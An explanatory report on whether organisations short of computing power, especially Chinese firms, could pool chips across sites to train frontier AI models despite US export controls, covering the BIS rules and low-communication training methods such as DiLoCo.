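# Can organisations short of computing power get round chip export controls by pooling it?

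## What would it mean to pool computing power under export controls?

Pooling computing power means that two or more independent organisations use their chips to train a single AI model together. This matters for export controls because the United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly to keep Chinese companies from training models as capable as the best American ones. Researchers have found ways to train one model on computers in many places, so organisations that each hold few chips might combine them. Could such a group train a model that no member could train alone, whether because its members are barred from buying enough chips or because they cannot afford them?

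Organisations can lack computing power for legal or financial reasons. A company in Shanghai may be barred from buying the best American chips even if it has the money, while a group of European universities may be unable to afford them. Both count as compute-poor in this report, and a coalition is any set of independent organisations that trains one model together.

Chips matter so much in export controls because governments have little else to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over, and only a few firms can make the best ones.

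### How training uses chips

A language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. In training, the computer takes a batch of text, runs the model to predict each next fragment of a word (a token), and measures the error in its predictions. It then computes the gradient, which is how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Finally, it shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with the next batch.

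Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and an accelerator is a processor built to do many of these operations at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which has a specified peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models and hardware, converts other chips into "H100 equivalents" on that basis in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

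Training compute is the total number of operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One way to estimate it starts from the model. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token, so compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, provided the model uses all its parameters every time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists for it. The other way starts from the hardware:

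training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × running time

The argument for pooling is that the product in this formula is the same whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. The main argument against it is that pooled chips may achieve a smaller share of their peak speed, because that share depends on how quickly they can exchange data.

Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) is too big to fit on one chip and far too much work for one chip to train, so developers join many chips into a cluster that works as a single system. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every batch, the groups exchange their gradients and average them, so that all the copies begin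 the next batch with identical parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example. If a batch takes four seconds to compute and one second to synchronise, the chips lose a fifth of their time. If the same data travels over the public internet and synchronising takes 60 seconds, the chips compute for four seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. Sixteen equal sites linked in that way would do about as much work as one site computing without interruption.

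This is why frontier developers have put their accelerators close together and paid for very fast links (the interconnect) between them. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, gives a figure of around 20,000 chips for the systems of the time and suggests that later ones may need millions. Low-communication methods, which let distant sites exchange data rarely or in compressed form, make it worth asking whether a scattered coalition could do the same job.

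### How much computing power is at stake

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, some 24 times as much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so training Grok 4 was equivalent to running one for about 15 million years.

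Both figures are Epoch AI's estimates. It based the GPT-4 figure on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. For Grok 4, it relied largely on public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague. It estimates that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million and used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year.

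A single H100 would need 28,000 years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. A developer short of chips can train for longer, but if the run takes too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. In its projections to 2030, Epoch AI assumes that runs last between two and nine months. Nine months is about 6,600 hours, so such a run needs at least 37,000 H100s running continuously.

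An organisation with 5,000 H100s would need more than five and a half years for such a run. Ten of them together could finish in just under seven months if the distance between their sites didn't slow the work. If slow links halved the useful work, the run would last more than thirteen months and fall outside the window. A run of GPT-4's size takes about 10 million H100-hours at the same rate of work, so each of the ten could do it alone in three months. Whether an organisation is compute-poor therefore depends on the date and on the model it wants to match, and the computing power a coalition needs to reach the frontier changes over time.

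The growth rate of frontier training compute is fairly clear up to 2025 but unclear after that. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, though not with every release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training. There is no comparable public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often treat the exact number as proprietary, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Extrapolating fivefold growth for another year would put the largest runs above 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

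### Four kinds of coalition

The organisations that might pool chips have little in common, and a finding about one group often does not apply to another, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds of coalition.

*Companies inside a restricted country* are the most obvious candidates, and China is the main case. Computing power is scarce there, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, partly because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Chinese researchers have responded by combining what they have. Tom's Hardware's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* describes efforts to join scarce Nvidia A100s with weaker but easier-to-get chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, in one training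 cluster. It also relays a thinly documented claim that a Chinese developer had trained a single model across several data centres. That would be one developer using several sites, rather than rival companies sharing a training run. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms form alliances to build domestic ecosystem amid US curbs* covers two industry alliances, one of which links model developers with chip makers. Their stated aim is a domestic ecosystem that depends less on foreign technology. Training a model jointly would be a much bigger commitment.

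*Restricted companies with partners or data centres abroad* could use chips that never enter the restricted country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Such a company might rent accelerators in a third country and use them over the network (remote access), or train jointly with a foreign partner that owns accelerators. Either way, the chips' location no longer shows who benefits from them, which is a problem for rules that developed around the shipment of goods.

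*Organisations in unrestricted countries that are short of chips* include universities, smaller companies and governments. The fullest proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%, and proposes that mid-sized countries pool data centres, researchers and data. The economic reasoning is sound, though limited. A companion essay, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies: writing costs the same however many people read the book, so countries save money by sharing that cost, while each can print its own copies. Countries also need to share because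 a single national supercomputer can be too small. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs (the common type of accelerator). Even if each matched an H100 and did nothing else for nine months, Jupiter could not complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

It is more doubtful whether sharing is enough. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects five American technology companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 and argues that no coalition of middle powers could come near such sums. Abecassis and his co-signatories accept that they cannot match American spending in the short term, and count on better methods and a narrower focus to make up the difference. Their plan therefore depends on research as well as pooled chips. So far, such groups have also taken on smaller projects than training a frontier model. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) gives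 the example of a coalition of laboratories and cloud providers that pooled computing power to run the Swiss-built open-source model Apertus for users, not to train it.

*Open networks of volunteers and small firms* pool chips over the internet from people and companies that may never have met. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have each trained models of around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. When Prime Intellect began work in 2025 on INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that success would further change the number of potential players in advanced AI. But the start-ups in this field have little money. Kryś and colleagues estimated that they had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks the Grok 4 training run cost. Such a network may also have members in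 restricted countries, in which case it raises some of the same questions as the coalitions of Chinese companies.

### What "getting round" a control can mean

People who say that pooling gets round export controls may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most obvious way to get round export controls is to break them. The typical offence is diversion, which means delivering controlled chips to a buyer or country they were not licensed for. Evidence of diversion comes from investigations and court cases. Diverted chips can end up in a pool, but the offence is delivering them, whether or not the buyer shares them.

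A coalition might instead follow the rules but defeat their purpose. If every member obtained its chips lawfully, and a restricted company still came out of the joint training run with a model as good as the best American ones, the policy would have failed even though prosecutors had no case. Establishing this requires knowing both what the law permits and how good the resulting model is.

The weakest claim is that pooling reduces the effect of the controls. A coalition may train a better model than its members could have trained alone but still be behind the frontier, or it may reach a given level a year later and at twice the cost. In either case the controls still hold the members back, but less than they would have without pooling. The reduction is a matter of degree and should be measured against what the members would have achieved separately.

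The phrase may not apply to organisations in unrestricted countries. If they buy their chips lawfully and train for themselves, they break no rule, and the policy was not aimed at them. Their obstacle is mostly cost. The mid-sized countries' plan depends on American consent. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that computing power in practice means US-produced GPUs, and that European expansion assumes continued access to them. A difficulty could still arise if such a coalition released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run, because Chinese companies could use it too.

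### Distributed, multi-party and decentralised training

Writers often use the terms distributed, multi-party and decentralised training interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. Distributed training means training one model on computers at several distant sites, whoever owns them. It is also multi-party if the sites belong to different organisations, and decentralised if, in addition, no central coordinator runs the process. A company that links two of its own data centres is doing only distributed training. Five national laboratories that follow a common schedule from a joint office are doing multi-party training, but it is not decentralised because the office coordinates them.

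Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" more narrowly, for sites under one central coordinator, and contrast it with "decentralised". They also sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of places. Grok 3 had one party and one place, GPT-4.5 had one party and several data centres, and INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model, had many contributors in many places. They found no example of many parties in one place, though organisations that could put their chips in the same building would avoid the problem of slow links. A coalition whose only obstacle is money may do better to pay jointly for one large data centre, and the blueprint for mid-sized countries also favours a few core facilities.

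Coordination also matters for enforcement, because an agency can question, license or fine a coordinator. In a fully decentralised run, the participating computers would assign tasks among themselves, check each other's work by cryptographic proof, and continue if some of them dropped out. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training system had achieved this, although Prime Intellect had made it a goal. The open networks of that time still relied on an organisation, or at least a central server, to coordinate the run.

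## How are the controls meant to limit frontier training?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the first rule by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own population. AI was one of several concerns. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS made limiting frontier training an explicit aim. It wanted to restrict more chips that "can be used to train frontier AI models" because it saw great military potential in such models.

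One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help to design nuclear weapons need advanced chips.

### The chain of reasoning

The United States limits chip sales in order to limit what a rival can train. The policy assumes that a model's capability depends on the compute spent on training it, that only a few kinds of chip can supply that much compute, and that few firms make those chips, all within reach of American law.

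*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rests on the premise that capability depends on compute. Harithas treats export controls, which are meant to shrink the target country's supply of computing power, as half of a strategy that also includes American investment to expand its own. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. If that is right, a country with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind every year. The premise is weaker if better methods can replace compute. It is also unclear whether a computing operation adds as much capability when performed across distant sites as it does in a single data centre. The best test of that is the quality of the models that distributed training runs have produced.

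The claim that compute depends on a few kinds of chip is partly about speed, since ordinary processors are far too slow for frontier training. It has also rested on the assumption that the chips must sit together in one operator's cluster. Pooling challenges that assumption, but how seriously depends on how well training works between distant sites and how many chips a coalition could gather.

American leverage comes from the small number of manufacturers, even though many of the factories are abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), American export law extends to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. The 2022 rule also restricted sales to China of machines for making advanced chips. In January 2025 BIS went further and gave the factories the job of screening orders. Under its *Implementation of Additional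 Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory or packaging company must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance, or the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chinese chipmaking matters so much to the policy because these controls don't help if China can make enough accelerators on its own.

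Even a complete ban on sales limits training only if the organisation that buys a chip also trains on it. An organisation that is barred from buying chips may still be able to rent them, obtain smuggled ones or train jointly with a foreign partner. Whether limiting sales also limits training therefore depends on what the law permits, how well agencies enforce it, and whether independent organisations have any reason to share their chips.

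### The interconnect test and the chips that passed it

Under the first version of the controls, which BIS issued in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two tests.

One test was whether the chip's interconnect could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all connections in both directions except those to the chip's working memory. The other was whether the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, reached 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second exactly meets this second threshold, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

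The interconnect figure is nearly 5,000 times what a one-gigabit internet connection carries. It describes links inside a cluster, where slow links would make even a fast chip less useful. BIS could therefore use link speed to separate chips for training large models from chips for other work.

The first rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing a chip's links without reducing its computing speed. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. CSIS counts 790,000 of them in China, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In its 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the first rule with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. That description fits the A800 and H800. If it is correct, slower links did little to hinder Chinese developers,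 even before low-communication training had been used on large models.

BIS stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China with a rule issued in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November, but by then the chips were in Chinese data centres. In 2022 the agency had refused to give industry a long delay before the first rule applied, partly because it worried that Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile. Export rules don't take back chips already sold, so the A800s and H800s remain available to any Chinese coalition.

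### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test. In one reply to a commenter, BIS still wrote that it was keeping it, but the new thresholds contain no such test, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the press release that accompanied the rule, confirms the removal. What remained was a measure of arithmetic, which BIS renamed total processing performance (TPP):

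TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as manufacturers do in their datasheets. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. Some chips can reach a higher advertised speed by skipping zeros in their calculations, but BIS disregards this higher speed.

The H100's specified peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half that speed, about 989 trillion operations per second, so the TPP is the same (989 × 16). This is more than three times the threshold, which BIS left at 4,800.

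Manufacturers could get around a threshold for each chip by making smaller chips and selling more of them. BIS added a second measure, performance density, to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. If a manufacturer cut a chip like the H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would be unchanged because its area would also be a quarter of the original. To bring a TPP of 15,800 under the highest density threshold, 5.92, the original chip would have to be a square more than five centimetres on each side.

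The two measures together sort data-centre chips as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China needed under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |
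| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence |
| All other combinations | | No licence on grounds of performance |

Small chips can still escape the controls. If the manufacturer cut the same chip into ten pieces, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would not be controlled at any density. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are also exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Four such cards can together have a higher TPP than an H100. These exemptions matter most to open networks of volunteers and small firms, whose members are likely to own consumer hardware.

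The rule also changed whose purchases BIS controls. Press reports had described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS responded by requiring a licence for sales of controlled chips to restricted companies anywhere in the world. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe now needed a licence, as sales to its parent did. Renting chips was harder to deal with, and BIS asked cloud providers and others for comments on possible rules.

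### What the change means for pooling

Limiting the speed of links between chips becomes less effective as training needs less communication. If distant sites can train one model over ordinary network connections, a somewhat slower link between neighbouring chips is a minor handicap. If the United States had kept relying on the interconnect test, improvements in low-communication training would have steadily weakened its controls, even if no Chinese company broke a rule.

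A control on chips' processing power doesn't erode in this way, because better communication doesn't increase the number of operations a chip can perform. A nine-month training run the size of Grok 4's takes at least 37,000 H100s. With chips just under the TPP floor of 1,600, it would take about 370,000, even if they were used as efficiently as the H100s. A coalition could in principle assemble that many, but it would have to buy, house and power ten times as many devices and keep them working together.

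The chip thresholds raise the cost of a given amount of compute, but they do not limit how many permitted chips an organisation may collect or whose chips it may combine with its own. In answer to a question about overlapping rules, BIS explained that its entry for AI chips is based on the performance of a single chip, while an older entry for computers adds up performance across several. Low-communication methods help organisations use large numbers of scattered, weaker chips, so they may make the permitted chips more useful.

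### Changes from December 2024 to mid-2026

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls from processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed next to an accelerator's processor, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. As of February 2025, BIS's chip entry covered HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package, but not memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. The limit therefore mostly affects Chinese companies that want to build their own accelerators, rather than developers that want to buy finished ones.

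The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with volume limits for many countries. In *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers that accepted security conditions access to American models and large clusters. Most of the obligations were to start on 15 May 2025, but that month, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

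Some exporters may have concluded that the older rules had also lapsed. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, described in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, clarified that they had not. Sales to restricted companies outside China still need a licence, as they have since November 2023.

The US government has switched between restricting and allowing sales of individual chips to China. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, weak enough to stay under the October 2023 thresholds. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, says the H20 was the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences.

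On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the threshold for needing a licence and well above the H100's TPP of 15,800.

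Applicants must certify that American customers will not have to wait for the same chips, have an independent laboratory in the United States test samples, and show that the Chinese buyer screens its users. For pooling, it matters more that the policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in a third country, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial. The revised policy therefore favours sending chips to China over letting Chinese companies build up their own stock elsewhere.

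In BIS's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler justified controlled sales of the H200 by saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". This is a different aim from keeping China as far behind as possible. Tang and Tran find that the decision to allow the sales leaves unresolved whether the controls are meant to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions in which it develops. The purpose affects how much pooling matters, because a coalition that catches up two years late would defeat a cap but be compatible with a policy of delay.

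### What the controls have achieved

Defenders of the controls point to the difference in computing power. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The Chinese total consists of the 790,000 A800s and H800s, another 1.9 million Nvidia chips adapted for China, mainly H20s, and 1.9 million Ascend chips from Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign data centres. On this count, more than half of China's accelerators were American designs that Nvidia had modified to comply with the rules.

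Counting chips understates the gap, because the American ones are more powerful on average. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. At that ratio, 1.9 million H20s would match only about 320,000 H200s. The shares of world computing capacity in the mid-sized countries' blueprint also suggest this, with a ratio of five to one.

It is harder to know how much of the gap the controls caused. American technology companies spend far more on data centres than anyone else, and would probably have owned most of the world's accelerators even without controls. A better test would be to compare China's present stock with what its companies would have bought without the controls, which neither figure does. Still, Nvidia sold millions of deliberately weakened chips in China, which suggests strong demand for better ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not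 the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the policy but acknowledges evidence that controls limit the compute of Chinese companies.

Harithas warns against relying on national totals, because he thinks what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders. He thought China could already equal the largest American clusters of the time, which had around 100,000 GPUs, and could possibly keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. He expects the controls to have their main effect later, if a frontier model comes to need millions of chips and a mixture of modified, smuggled and domestic ones is no longer enough. The case for controls therefore depends on training compute continuing to grow. Pooling could help in the meantime, since a country gains most from it when it has enough chips in total but too few in any one place.

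Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in its April 2026 commentary that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. It gives three reasons. Smugglers get some chips past the controls. Developers can now improve models with better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware, as well as with more computing power. And a country may benefit more from spreading AI through its economy than from having the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that released a competitive open-weight model at a much lower cost than its American rivals.

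The argument about efficiency is partly right, because DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with restricted access to chips can come close to the frontier. But a developer with more chips can adopt the same improvements, especially when they are published, and still have more compute. Efficiency lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability, so it closes the gap at the frontier only if the leaders cannot use their extra compute to move ahead again. Chatham House wants governments to supplement the controls rather than abandon them, with measures including thresholds for training compute and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

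### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Another objection is that the controls are self-defeating because they give China a reason to make its own chips. After the first rule, a commenter told BIS that the rule had given Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill gaps in the market, and said it had aimed the controls at items that China needed but did not make.

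It is plausible that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer that can buy the best American chips has little reason to use inferior domestic ones with immature software. If it cannot buy American chips, or fears losing access to them next year, it buys domestic chips instead, which gives their maker revenue and experience. Tang and Tran add that every new condition on American chips, such as closer checks on their users, gives buyers more reason to avoid them. CSIS describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from the whole chip supply chain, including chip design software.

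Yet China's push for self-sufficiency began before the October 2022 rule. SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, had achieved 7-nanometre production by the end of that year, using older machines in a way that experts had not thought possible. The rule came too late to explain this, although earlier American restrictions on particular Chinese companies may have contributed. According to Tang and Tran, the H200 decision, which relaxed the controls, does not appear to have changed China's plans either. They cite reports that Beijing has approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys a minimum quantity of domestic ones. If China pursues its own chips whether Washington tightens or loosens the controls, they may have hastened the effort at the start but have less influence on it now.

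The restrictions on chipmaking machines and HBM also have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Chinese factories to meet the demand that the chip controls create. Estimates of these factories' output differ in what they count. CSIS expected 1.9 million Huawei accelerators over 2024 and 2025. Tang and Tran cite researchers who put potential H200 sales to China at just under a million, more than twice the number of comparable high-end accelerators they expect Chinese factories to make in 2026, which implies fewer than half a million such chips that year. The claim that the controls accelerate Chinese chipmaking is credible, but the size of any acceleration is unknown because no one has measured how many chips China would make without them. Either way, each accelerator made in China adds to the stock that Chinese companies could pool without buying from the United States.

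## How can one model be trained on computers far apart?

Distant sites can train one model together if each works alone between occasional exchanges of data. Ordinary training requires an exchange at every step. Methods developed since 2023 remove most of these exchanges but keep most of the ordinary procedure.

### Splitting the data and splitting the model

In ordinary data-parallel training, M groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text, average their gradients at every step:

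g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

Each group feeds this average to its optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. Apart from rounding differences, the result is the same as if a single computer had processed the whole batch.

The drawback is that every group must send and receive a number for each parameter at each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days. Training takes some 235,000 steps, so the full run would last about 5,000 years.

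Data parallelism divides the training text while keeping the model whole. Frontier models are too big for one chip, so developers also divide the model, in two main ways. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers. Each group passes its results (activations) to the group with the next layers, and gradients return along the same route. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer, so the chips must combine partial results several times per layer before continuing. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism among chips with the fastest links.

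Both methods need communication within every step, and the data sent grows with the amount of text. Suppose a model passes on 12,000 numbers per token at each boundary between groups, at 2 bytes each. Processing a batch of 4 million tokens then requires sending nearly 100 gigabytes (GB) forward across each boundary, and as much back. A site can't delay the transfer, because the next group has nothing to work on until the data arrives.

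Pipeline parallelism can appeal to a coalition of small members because no site needs room for the whole model. It also needs less communication relative to computation as models grow. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the data crossing a boundary doubles, but the computation in each layer quadruples. Epoch AI reports that the start-up Pluralis Research compressed activations by up to a hundredfold and trained a model of 8 billion parameters in this way. Still, in 2025 Kryś and colleagues treated whether tensor and pipeline parallelism could achieve savings like those in data parallelism as an open question. Most work on distant sites therefore splits the model within each site, where links are faster, and uses data parallelism between sites.

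### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for data parallelism over slow links is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It adapts ideas from federated learning, a way to train models on data that stays on its owners' devices. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
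2. Each site m trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others. It uses a standard optimiser, AdamW, which is called the inner optimiser here. At the end its parameters are θ_m.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

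The outer optimiser treats Δ as though it were a gradient, and researchers call it the outer gradient. DiLoCo uses a rule called Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running record v of earlier outer gradients:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much earlier rounds influence the update, and η sets the update's size. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the new θ is the average of the sites' models. Momentum pushes the model further in the direction of recent rounds, and in the 2023 tests it gave better models than plain averaging. The case for DiLoCo rests on experiments because the theory is incomplete, since Δ is generally not the true gradient of any function.

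In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Eight sites then trained it for 128 rounds of 500 steps, and it reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute reached 15.30 and exchanged data 500 times as often. A single site reached 14.72 by taking eight times as many steps, but it needed eight times as long.

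Exchanging data even less often made the model only slightly worse. With 1,000 training steps between exchanges instead of 50, its perplexity was 2.9% higher. The sites also didn't need similar data. When the researchers sorted the text by content, so that each site trained on a different kind, the final model was about as good as when they shuffled it. Members of a coalition could therefore train on their own text without sharing it. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

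### A worked example

At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it between sites over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Averaging takes longer than sending one copy. Sites commonly average with an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every participant with the combined result. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give the minimum time for an all-reduce as

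time = (2N / W) × (1 − 1/R) + ε

where N is the amount of data in one copy, W the bandwidth, R the number of participants and ε the delay on the line. With two participants this is about the time to send one copy. With ten it is 1.8 times as long, and with many it approaches double.

Suppose each site needs 10 seconds per training step. The table shows the share of time the sites spend computing if they stop work during each exchange.

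| Exchange | Data per copy | Time to send one copy | Computing time between exchanges | Share of time computing | Share if the all-reduce doubles the exchange time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200 GB | 1,600 s | 10 s | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Every 500 steps | 200 GB | 1,600 s | 5,000 s | 76% | 61% |
| Every 500 steps, compressed fourfold | 50 GB | 400 s | 5,000 s | 93% | 86% |
| Every 500 steps, compressed a hundredfold | 2 GB | 16 s | 5,000 s | 99.7% | 99.4% |

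Ordinary data parallelism is unworkable over such a link. If the computers exchange data only once every 500 steps, communication adds about a third to the computing time, which is substantial but tolerable. Also compressing the data a hundredfold makes the delay negligible.

The result depends on the sites' computing power as well as the speed of the link. If each member of a coalition had ten times as many chips and finished a step in one second, 500 steps would take 500 seconds, and the uncompressed exchange would again take most of the time. Large sites therefore need faster links than small ones, though their owners can better afford them.

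Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, with each step taking 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism needed a link of 324 gigabits per second to spend 95% of the time computing. DiLoCo needed 34 gigabits per second when exchanging data every 100 steps, and 13 when exchanging it every 300. Even these lower speeds require connections that data centres can have but households can't.

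### Sending less data, and sending it during the work

Hundredfold compression is more than the main experiments have used. The simplest way to compress an exchange is quantisation, which means sending each number with fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Cutting the outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.09%, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. Simple quantisation therefore cuts the data sent by about a factor of four before quality drops sharply.

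Another way is sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both methods throw information away, and error feedback is a way of getting it back later. Each site keeps a record e of what it has failed to send, and adds this to the next message:

message = compress(Δ + e)

new e = Δ + e − message

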